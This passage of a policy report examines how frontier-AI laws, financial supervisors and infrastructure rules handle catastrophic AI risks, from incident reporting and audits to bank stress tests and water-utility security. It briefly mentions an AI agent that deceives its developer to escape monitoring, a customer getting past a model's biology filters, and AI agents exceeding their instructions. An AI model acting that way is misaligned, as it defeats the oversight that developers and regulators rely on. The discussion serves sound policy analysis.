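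Of the three dangers, this definition names only biology. The law makes an exception for information that is publicly available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", and leaves it to a court to decide what counts as similar. That could revive the dispute about the answers Relman received. A company could say that every fact in such an answer was already public, and Jasper Götting would reply that a complete answer is not similar to scattered pieces.

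The definition doesn't mention power or water, and it covers cyberattacks only when the AI acts without meaningful supervision. If the attacker in Mexico had reached the water utility's pumps and caused a disaster while directing Claude, the attack would probably not have counted, because a person was in charge. Yet most warnings about infrastructure describe attacks by people directing AI. For biological weapons, the definition includes a model that merely helps a person make one. Criminal law already covers the person in both cases, so it is a weak defence of the narrower rule for cyberattacks.

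The three laws cover finance only through monetary damage, and they leave out most of the feared scenarios. It is not a crime for similar trading models to all sell at once, and all three laws exclude losses in the value of shares. A bank run caused by AI agents wouldn't count either if the customers had allowed the agents to move their money. Fraud could count as theft, but it would have to reach $1 billion, 40 times the $25 million theft by a fake finance chief, in a single incident and without meaningful human supervision.

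An attack on payment systems fits the definition better. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) cites a 2021 warning by Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that a cyberattack could trigger a market collapse if banks lost the ability to track payments. An AI agent that carried out such an attack by itself could meet the definition if it destroyed more than $1 billion of property. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the office that administers it in the state's Department of Financial Services, but this does not widen the list of harms.

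The EU's definition is wider. It covers risks specific to the most capable models that have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", through the many products that companies build on one model. The Code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It mentions critical infrastructure as a possible target of cyberattacks, and the Act counts a serious and irreversible disruption of it as a serious incident, regardless of who directed the AI. Neither the definition nor the list of compulsory risks mentions the financial system, though the Act's preamble refers to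 economic security.

### An imagined model in Illinois

The company in the example finishes a new model in the spring of 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), it has already registered with the state's emergency management agency and published a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework includes a threshold for biology that the company chose itself. The new model crosses this threshold because the company's tests show that beginners who use it plan their work almost as well as trained biologists.

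The state can't forbid the release. In its framework, the company promises filters on dangerous biological questions and limits on who can use the model without them, and the law obliges it to keep that promise. Before or at release, it must publish a summary of the tests, the results and the role of outside evaluators. It may black out details that would endanger the public, but must describe what it removed and why. The company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Companies already publish such frameworks voluntarily, so the main change is that breaking one becomes an offence.

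A few months later, a customer gets past the filters and starts to plan an attack. The company notices and closes the account, but it doesn't have to tell the state, because in a case like this a reportable incident requires actual harm. If the customer succeeds and many people fall seriously ill, the company must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its model contributed. By then health agencies will probably know about the outbreak, though the report could help them find its source. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are much more common, so the authorities can learn from them before anyone dies.

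The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows the same gap. Nobody was killed or injured, so the state laws would probably require a developer to report a similar event only if its agents had deceived it to escape its monitoring and had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI wants a wider duty, and Lehane proposes that a developer should promptly notify any organisation whose security its models bypass during development or testing, if the models also gain significant access to the organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

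### Who checks the developer

The company in Illinois could also claim to have run tests that it skipped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California would have to learn about this from "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of its attorney general. The law firm Akerman makes a similar point about New York. Whistleblowers may be more useful than this suggests, because a single employee who knows that a test never happened can expose the false claim, and both California and Illinois forbid companies to punish safety staff who report such things. Still, depending on someone to come forward is risky.

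Illinois requires an annual audit. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and must report whether the company substantially complied with the law, any important departures, and how good its internal controls are. But an auditor could confirm that the company ran every test it had promised without knowing whether the tests were any good. The law requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, but an accounting firm could perhaps meet that condition by hiring a few consultants.

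The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The law forbids them to have a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient. The state could address this by assigning auditors. Lehane endorsed two California bills that would partly do so. One would designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would register AI auditors and set rules for their independence. Both had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision.

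He would prefer technical assessments to be a federal requirement, with common rules on assessors' qualifications and access to secrets. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI, a federal centre that works on AI standards and testing, the government's main institution for frontier safety. This would probably improve the tests more than the Illinois audit would, because a government tester could run its own tests instead of checking the company's paperwork. CAISI would need to pay well enough to compete with AI companies for the few specialists.

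### The cost to small developers

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could lead some to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of AI laws in general, such as those on children's safety, but the objection is weak against these three laws. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under them. A small company that trains its own model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but the main fines apply only to companies with revenue over $500 million. The objection is stronger against the EU's threshold, which applies regardless of revenue.

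A more serious problem is that the laws may cover too few developers. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has few sales would not have to publish a framework or, in Illinois, undergo the audit. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that another law may then be needed. Open-weight models that trail the frontier by only months could bring about that risk sooner.

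### States, Congress and the White House

Companies also complain about having to obey several states at once. Schruers's association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The savings estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The bill count includes AI bills of every kind, but the three frontier laws share their main definitions. A company that reports within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit has dealt with most of the differences between them. Lehane hopes that more states will copy these rules until Congress adopts them nationally.

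The Trump administration has tried to block state AI laws without a new federal statute. In December 2025 it issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that a Republican's bill on frontier models was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Congress has that power, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

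Later proposals have been milder. A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set a minimum and allow stricter state laws to stand.

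A federal minimum would let Illinois keep its audits, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. For example, a state rule that requires reports within 72 hours, but only after someone is hurt, has a stricter deadline but narrower coverage than a federal rule that allows 15 days but includes near misses. Illinois already lets developers comply with a future federal law instead of its own, provided that the state designates the federal law as equivalent and that law requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

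Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

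## The case for acting through financial supervisors

Congress may need years to agree on a law for AI developers, but financial supervisors can already tell banks what to do. On 7 July 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), using its existing powers, gave the banks it supervises directly until 31 October to explain how they would defend themselves against attackers who use AI. A bank supervisor can read a bank's internal reports, send in inspectors, order the bank to fix a weakness and restrict its business if it refuses.

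These powers matter because the American laws on frontier models leave out most of the ways AI could disrupt the financial system. A supervisor can also act when a bank can't explain how it would keep making payments if its software failed, without having to show that a model could cause a catastrophe. But supervisors oversee the firms that use AI, and have much less power over the companies that build it.

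### What officials asked for in 2026

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to coordinate national regulators. The FSB can't make laws. In August, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026), he warned about frontier models and a possible disorderly fall in markets. He asked governments to make the safe release of models a priority (FSB, 2026) and told financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bank supervisors can enforce the request to prepare but not the one about releasing models safely, so the letter is partly an admission that they can't manage the danger alone.

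The ECB made more specific demands. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told bank chief executives to repair software flaws faster, watch their networks more closely and check whether their suppliers were ready, and, in the longer term, to replace old systems and get better at recovering from attacks. The letter went to 110 banks, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026), and the ECB planned no penalties for those that failed to comply. It can still compare banks' plans and intervene where they are weak.

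Three weeks after the deadline, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest supervisory review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. Nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor scores. These findings suggest that banks were struggling to meet expectations that existed before the letter. They provide little evidence about whether the banks' plans will work, because the banks had only just submitted them.

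The IMF published the broadest set of proposals. In it, Adrian and colleagues recommend that national authorities:

- include AI-enabled attacks on shared software and suppliers when they monitor financial stability;
- oversee the main cloud and AI suppliers, and find out how easily firms could replace them;
- plan jointly with the energy, telecoms and other sectors on which finance depends;
- run exercises that combine technical breakdowns with their financial consequences;
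- require prompt reports of cyber incidents in a standard form;
- coordinate internationally on testing AI models and on basic safeguards;
- make sure that supervisors and firms have enough money and specialists.

Their subject is cybersecurity, so none of the seven actions deals directly with trading models that sell together or with customers' AI agents.

### Knowing who depends on what

Monitoring requires the fewest resources of these tools, and the others depend on it. In October 2025 the FSB gave the G20 a report on how to monitor AI in finance, according to Mondo Visione's *Incomplete Reform Implementation Leaves Financial System Vulnerable To Shocks, Warns FSB Chair* (2025). The FSB recommended building indicators from surveys, shared data and supervisors' contacts with firms. A survey could reveal, for example, that 40 of a country's 50 largest banks buy from the same AI company,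 as could the reports Danielsson wants from firms.

Standard incident reports would help supervisors respond to attacks on shared software. Suppose three banks report payment faults on the same morning. If each report has to name the software and suppliers affected, the supervisor may notice that all three banks use the same component and warn other banks before the attacker reaches them.

British figures on cyber incidents are hard to interpret without details of each incident. Firms reported 38 to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in October 2026, 52% above the previous peak in an 18-month period, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026). A rise from about 25 to 38 is probably too large to be chance if the incidents were independent. But a single failure at a supplier could produce a dozen reports, and the monthly total would be the same if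 there had been a dozen separate attacks.

### Tests in which several firms fail

A stress test checks whether a bank would survive a hypothetical disaster. In the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, 109 banks had to assume that their defences had failed and an attacker had damaged the databases of their core systems. Each bank explained how it would respond and recover, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test.

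Testing banks separately can miss a danger to the whole system. Imagine ten banks, each of which owes every other bank $1 billion by noon and holds $2 billion in cash. One bank's computers fail, so it can receive payments but not send them. The other nine are each $1 billion short, which they can cover with their cash. A supervisor could test the failure of each of the ten banks in turn, and the system would pass every time. But if the computers at three banks fail together because they run the same software, the other seven banks are each $3 billion short and can't pay everything they owe.

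A central bank can lend to banks that run short of cash when their systems fail. In 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York left it unable to deliver securities and collect payment for them, and it borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve. The loan worked because the bank was solvent and the Federal Reserve's own systems were running. Adrian and colleagues therefore want central banks to include cyberattacks in their plans for emergency lending, and to test how prolonged outages would affect banks' cash and the price of assets they might have to sell.

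The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that warns of threats to the whole financial system, has already outlined scenarios that include a gradual loss of confidence in smaller banks and coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems, perhaps worsened by false rumours, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. To test for herding as well, supervisors could give many firms' trading models the same hypothetical shock and add up the resulting sales.

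In November the Bank of England warned that AI agents and open-weight models had made cyber risk a more pronounced threat to financial stability. In the same report, it announced changes that will lower large banks' core capital requirements by about half a percentage point, according to Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026). The warning and the changes conflict less than they appear to, because more capital is of limited use in an outage, where it can absorb losses but can't restart a payment system.

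### Oversight of suppliers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They can then inspect those suppliers, demand information from them and recommend changes.

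A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for at most six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. The authorities can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national regulators can make banks stop using that supplier. This threat is weakest against the most important suppliers, because cutting off a cloud company that half the banks rely on could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

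Britain's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier after consulting the regulators, which can then set standards for the services it provides to financial firms. They can also require the supplier to test those services and report incidents. Like DORA, the regime leaves each bank responsible for its choice of supplier.

Neither regime initially covered the specialist AI developers. The first EU list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also develops frontier models, but it was listed as a cloud supplier. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies. The EU revises its list every year and the Treasury can designate a company at any time, so this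 may have changed.

The omission may matter less than it seems, because many banks buy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a cloud company that is on the EU list. Inspectors can ask that company what would happen if the model became unavailable, but they would find it harder to learn how the developer tests an update that could change the behaviour of hundreds of banks' systems overnight.

### Stopping trades and slowing withdrawals

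Supervisors and exchanges already have ways to stop automated trading. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once, which would stop a single faulty or manipulative program. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A shut-off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the firm can manage without the program.

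Circuit breakers, which pause trading in a whole market, are better suited to herding. For most of the trading day, American exchanges will stop trading in shares for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7%. Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, a five-second halt in one futures market was enough for prices to start recovering.

But a pause can encourage people to sell sooner. China abandoned its circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, when investors appeared to be rushing to sell before each halt. This fits Danielsson's account of why firms run. A firm that expects the market to close has more to lose by staying, so a smaller chance of a crisis will make it sell. AI models could learn to anticipate a halt faster than people do. Neither kind of shut-off does much about collusion, which causes no sudden fall in prices.

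AI agents that move customers' savings need a different kind of limit. Barr wants explicit consent to each action. But Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks it is unrealistic to involve a person in everything an agent does, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). A compromise would be to let agents make small transfers freely and require the customer's approval for large ones.

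The bank in the earlier example has $50 billion in deposits. Agents could withdraw $10 billion of that in minutes, but the bank can raise only $5 billion in an hour. If each agent could move no more than a tenth of its customer's balance per hour without approval, $1 billion would leave in the first hour and the full $10 billion would take ten hours, which gives the bank and its supervisor time to respond. The limit would not prevent the run, because worried customers might approve every transfer, and the limit itself could alarm them. The bank would also have to recognise which instructions come from an agent. A bank that imposed the limit alone might lose customers to its rivals, which is a good reason for a supervisor to impose it on all banks.

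### Containing a breach and rebuilding

Buch advised banks to assume that their outer defences will fail and to divide their networks into separate segments, so that an intruder in the email system can't reach payments. Adrian and colleagues give the same advice but acknowledge that such controls can be costly and difficult. Dividing a network also limits the damage from an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because the agent can reach fewer systems.

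Isolating a suspicious computer is harder when there is little time to respond. The European Systemic Risk Board warned that the time available has shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*. A bank may therefore have to let software disconnect a computer before anyone has checked it. If the software is wrong, the bank interrupts its own payments. Supervisors could ask banks to measure how often the software makes this mistake in exercises.

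If an attacker reaches the core systems, the bank has to rebuild them. Bailey's letter called for the ability to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning on machines with nothing installed. Ordinary backups may not be enough, because an intruder who entered a month ago may have left malicious software in every copy since then. The Paypers reports that draft British guidance from November 2026 says firms should be able to rebuild critical systems without backups that an attacker may have compromised. But a clean copy from five weeks ago lacks five weeks of payments, so the bank also needs a separate, protected record of transactions to know how much money its customers have.

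Breeden wants the financial sector to plan this kind of recovery "end-to-end", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). She is right that separate plans for each bank aren't enough. If 20 banks try to rebuild in the same week, they will compete for the same engineers and equipment, and a restored bank can't do much while the payment system is still down.

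Encryption is another problem that banks can't solve on their own. In late November the Bank of England told an industry roundtable that firms needed to act quickly on weaknesses in their encryption (Clancy, 2026, *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*). At a meeting on 2 December it urged banks to adopt, as soon as possible, encryption that a quantum computer can't break, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Bank of England urged lenders to upgrade quantum security*. Under the existing British timetable, firms should have a plan by 2028, move essential systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break banks' encryption, but CNA reports that breakthroughs by AI firms may have brought the danger closer.

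A bank that upgrades early gets only part of the benefit until the banks and payment systems it deals with can read its messages and verify its signatures. Each institution therefore has some reason to wait for the others. A supervisor is well placed to remove that reason by setting a common deadline.

### Whether AI needs its own rules

Many regulators think technology-neutral rules, which set the result a firm must achieve but not the method, can cover AI. Under such rules, a bank must be able to keep operating whether an AI agent, a flood or a careless engineer causes its systems to fail. The British guidance explains how existing rules apply to cybersecurity and adds no new ones. "Our response shouldn't always be more rules," said Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, according to ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (2026). Bailey called the ECB's warning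 sensible but preferred sharing knowledge of weaknesses with banks to issuing "edicts", CNA reports. In the United States, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter supervision of lower-risk uses of AI.

Rules about particular AI abilities could also become obsolete quickly. Adrian and colleagues mention a standard hacking test on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%, so it can no longer measure whether a later model is more dangerous. A banking rule that relied on that score would already need rewriting. Detailed rules can even do harm. Requiring banks to install every software fix within a day would protect them against fast attackers but leave less time to test the fixes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers.

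Those who want more specific rules reply that AI weakens the assumptions behind the existing ones. Adrian and colleagues argue that current resilience frameworks were not designed for AI that can search many systems for weaknesses at machine speed, and that supervisors should look beyond incidents at single firms. Breeden similarly says that the Bank of England's frameworks "were not built to contemplate" AI agents.

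The objection about single firms is a fair criticism of tests like the ECB's in 2024, although some exercises already involve several institutions. But a test in which several banks fail together doesn't have to mention AI. Without that focus, it would be just as useful in preparing for a faulty software update, and new models wouldn't make it outdated. The case for AI-specific rules is much stronger for customers' agents, because consent and liability become unclear when software decides to move money. For cyberattacks, supervisors should probably enforce their existing rules first, given that 92% of lenders had deficiencies.

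### Poorer countries with the same software

Banks in poorer countries run the same software with weaker defences, but these countries are likely to benefit least from this approach because their supervisors have fewer specialists. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups. According to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*, Bailey said many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI models.

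When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw. Suppose they used to need ten days after a fix was published to develop an attack, and AI cuts this to one. A bank that takes three days to install fixes was previously safe and is now exposed for two days. A bank that takes 30 days was already exposed for 20 and is now exposed for 29, so it remains the much easier target.

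Rich countries also have a selfish reason to help weakly defended banks abroad, because an attack on one can cause losses elsewhere. In 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered transfers of almost $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million. Bailey warned that differences in countries' laws, defences and ability to recover could let an incident in one place cause damage in another, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

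Adrian and colleagues recommend training, better access to information about threats, and simpler rules that a small supervisor can enforce. Where computing power is scarce, they suggest using frontier AI first to find flaws in the specialised software behind national payment systems. Vendors of that software tend to be slow to repair it, so the help has to include people who can fix the flaws. In the meantime, banks can monitor transactions more closely and hold unusual ones for a person to check.

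## The case for security duties on infrastructure operators

A small water company, like a bank in a poor country, depends on common equipment that attackers can study and employs few people who can protect it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year covered by its November 2026 review, 80 of them nationally significant. Those who want the law to demand better security from such companies start with how most attacks succeed. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak passwords or deception, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary. The NCSC says AI "did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them".

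If so, a power company can block many AI-aided attacks by taking the precautions it should already have taken against human hackers. Like stress tests for banks, a duty to take these precautions needn't mention AI, so the next model won't make it obsolete. The operator also has access to the plant, so it can unplug an exposed controller immediately, while the AI developer doesn't know the controller exists. The argument is weaker for flaws that nobody has found yet, which AI is getting better at finding. But a divided network and staff who can run the plant by hand limit the damage from those too.

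Security rules do little about failures of AI that operators have installed themselves, which a second set of proposals addresses.

### Keeping attackers out

In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a small water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies thought the hackers had probably got in because the device was reachable from the internet and still had its factory password. Basic precautions would probably have prevented the break-in at almost no cost. Staff avoided an emergency by switching to manual operation, which kept the water flowing.

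Most proposals would make such precautions compulsory. Operators would have to separate the office network from the plant, restrict remote access, report incidents and keep a manual fallback. The table lists the main existing and planned rules, including those for equipment makers and for AI inside the plant.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large operators in 18 sectors, including energy and water | Manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers; warn the authorities within 24 hours and report within 72 | National laws were due by October 2024, and many countries were late |
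| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | Design products securely and fix flaws during a support period | Reporting of exploited flaws from September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk class | Makers and users of AI safety components in services such as water, gas and electricity | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
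| US grid reliability standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and large power plants | Control network access, plan for recovery and report incidents | In force |
| US incident-reporting rule (CIRCIA) | About 316,000 organisations, as proposed | Report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Under White House review in November |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Adds data centres, IT service companies and critical suppliers to rules from 2018 | Notify regulators within 24 hours and report fully within 72 | Before Parliament in November |

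The American rules have the largest gaps. The grid standards carry fines of more than $1 million a day per violation, but they leave out most of the local lines that bring electricity to homes. Water utilities have no equivalent standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require basic cybersecurity from them under President Biden but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*).

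Congress passed the incident-reporting law in 2022, but it does not bind operators until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues the final rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says companies objected to the proposed rule's scope, cost and overlap with other reporting duties. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), the estimate of 316,000 organisations comes from CISA's 2024 proposal. The final rule could change it.

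A report filed after 72 hours is meant to help the next company, since it comes too late for one whose attacker needs 16 minutes, as in Booz Allen's laboratory. The 2026 attacks on American water utilities lasted months and reached at least seven states, so an early report could have protected later victims, provided CISA had staff to read it and the other utilities had someone to act on the warning.

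Failed attacks can provide the same warning without the damage. American grid operators already have to report some attempted break-ins by the end of the next day. The British government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

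The bill would also let regulators impose duties on designated suppliers to water, energy, health and transport operators, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A duty on one supplier could protect the many plants it can access remotely. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

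On 3 December Britain also announced a plan to ban public bodies and critical infrastructure, such as power plants, from paying ransoms to hackers (Deutschlandfunk's *In Großbritannien sollen Lösegeldzahlungen öffentlicher Einrichtungen an Hacker verboten werden* (2026)). Each payment helps finance the next attack, so operators as a group would be better off if none of them paid, even though an individual victim may be desperate to pay. Under the ban, an operator without clean backups would lose its quickest hope of restoring service. The ban would also do nothing to discourage a government that wants disruption rather than money.

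### Makers of insecure equipment

Aliquippa's utility should have changed the password, but the manufacturer could have designed the controller so that it would not work until someone did. Fixing the design is often cheaper. Suppose 5,000 utilities use a controller with a weak login, and its maker could correct the design for $1 million, or $200 per utility. If each utility had to buy separate protection for $2,000, the total would be $10 million.

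The maker has little reason to spend the $1 million if customers can't see the difference and bear the losses themselves. The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to change this with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But its main duties apply only to products sold from December 2027 and to older ones that someone substantially modifies. If a water company replaces a twentieth of its controllers each year, half of them will still predate the rules in 2037. Someone has to protect those older controllers, so duties on makers can't replace duties on operators.

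Liability would let victims recover their losses from the software's maker. A revised EU directive lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving negligence, but it doesn't cover a utility's own business losses. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. In the United States, software contracts usually limit what a customer can claim. The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to shift more liability to software makers, but Congress passed no such law during Biden's term.

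Makers object that they can't control how customers use a product for 20 years, which is a fair argument against making them pay for every break-in. A sensible division would hold the maker responsible for flaws it should have prevented or was slow to fix, and the operator responsible for not installing an available fix. Even then, an operator may have a good excuse, since many plants can't simply shut down for an update.

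### AI inside the plant

The most detailed advice on AI that operators install themselves is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which agencies from seven countries issued together. It is voluntary. It recommends that operators consider, before installing AI, whether the plant needs it or whether an established tool would do the job with less complexity.

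If AI is the best choice, operators should first test it away from the live plant. They should limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA advises that chatbots and similar language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false answers. Where possible, the plant should send data to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant, so that an intruder who took over the AI system would have no direct route to the equipment.

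A pump scheduler needs more access than this, since its purpose is to control equipment. Having a person approve every change could catch its errors but would remove much of the benefit, and CISA warns that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice. For the reservoir in the earlier example, a better safeguard would be a simple level switch that stops the pumps from drawing the water down too far and that the AI can't override. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on essential services, similarly holds that resilience often comes from measures outside cybersecurity, which specialists have to work out with the people who run the service.

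Human oversight can also fail when there are too many false alarms. CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with real ones. In a hypothetical example, an AI system checks 200 pumps each month, two of which are about to fail. It detects 90% of failing pumps but also raises an alarm for 5% of healthy ones, which produces an average of 1.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones a month. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% detection rate, but about 85% of the alarms would be false, and staff may soon start to ignore them.

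The right amount of human control depends on what the AI does. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose four kinds of oversight for AI that works in the physical world, to be chosen according to the complexity of the task, the risk and how severe the consequences could be. They argue that such systems can handle uncertainty that resembles their training data but struggle when one failure sets off others. An operator should therefore be more cautious about AI that responds to emergencies than about AI that plans maintenance, even if both perform well in normal conditions.

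The EU AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. A company that uses such a system will have to follow the maker's instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee it and keep its logs. It is not always clear which systems count as high-risk. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. The maker of a pump scheduler could argue that its product only saves electricity, even though a mistake could leave a city without water.

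In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a "kill switch" amendment that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. That is a reasonable objection to a national switch, which could itself interrupt services that rely on AI, but a poor one to a switch in each control room. CISA recommends that operators insist on such a switch in their contracts, along with full details of the AI in a product and, if possible, the ability to run it without a constant internet connection.

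It is much easier to get such terms before buying the system. Pendleton and colleagues base their Carnegie resilience agenda on this point. They want federal and state governments, companies and other organisations to apply the established practices for introducing risky technology to AI now, because reversing course later may be too expensive. They also think the current AI investment boom is strong enough to bear the cost. One of them, Kolasky, goes further in a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, which calls for mapping and hardening the systems that AI itself depends on, and for stress tests to find out whether the failure of one component would spread.

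One objection to these duties is that governments would be regulating something they know little about. According to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, knowledge of where operators use AI and how dependent on it they have become is limited. RAND Europe is working with AISI to develop indicators of the extent of AI use, the sources of fragility and the quality of safeguards. Detailed rules on particular models should probably wait for such evidence, but governments need not wait to require that operators be able to run their plants without AI, because that duty makes sense whichever AI system an operator has bought.

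### A town with 3,000 households

In a hypothetical American town of 8,000 people in 3,000 households, the water utility has four employees, a part-time computer contractor and $2 million a year in revenue. An AI system schedules the pumps.

A 2018 federal law already requires the utility to assess its risks, including cyber risks, every five years and to prepare an emergency plan. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the incident-reporting rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 and generally to exempt small businesses, with exceptions. The 2024 proposal included an exception for water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the utility would have to report. No federal rule requires it to separate its networks, and the guidance on AI is voluntary.

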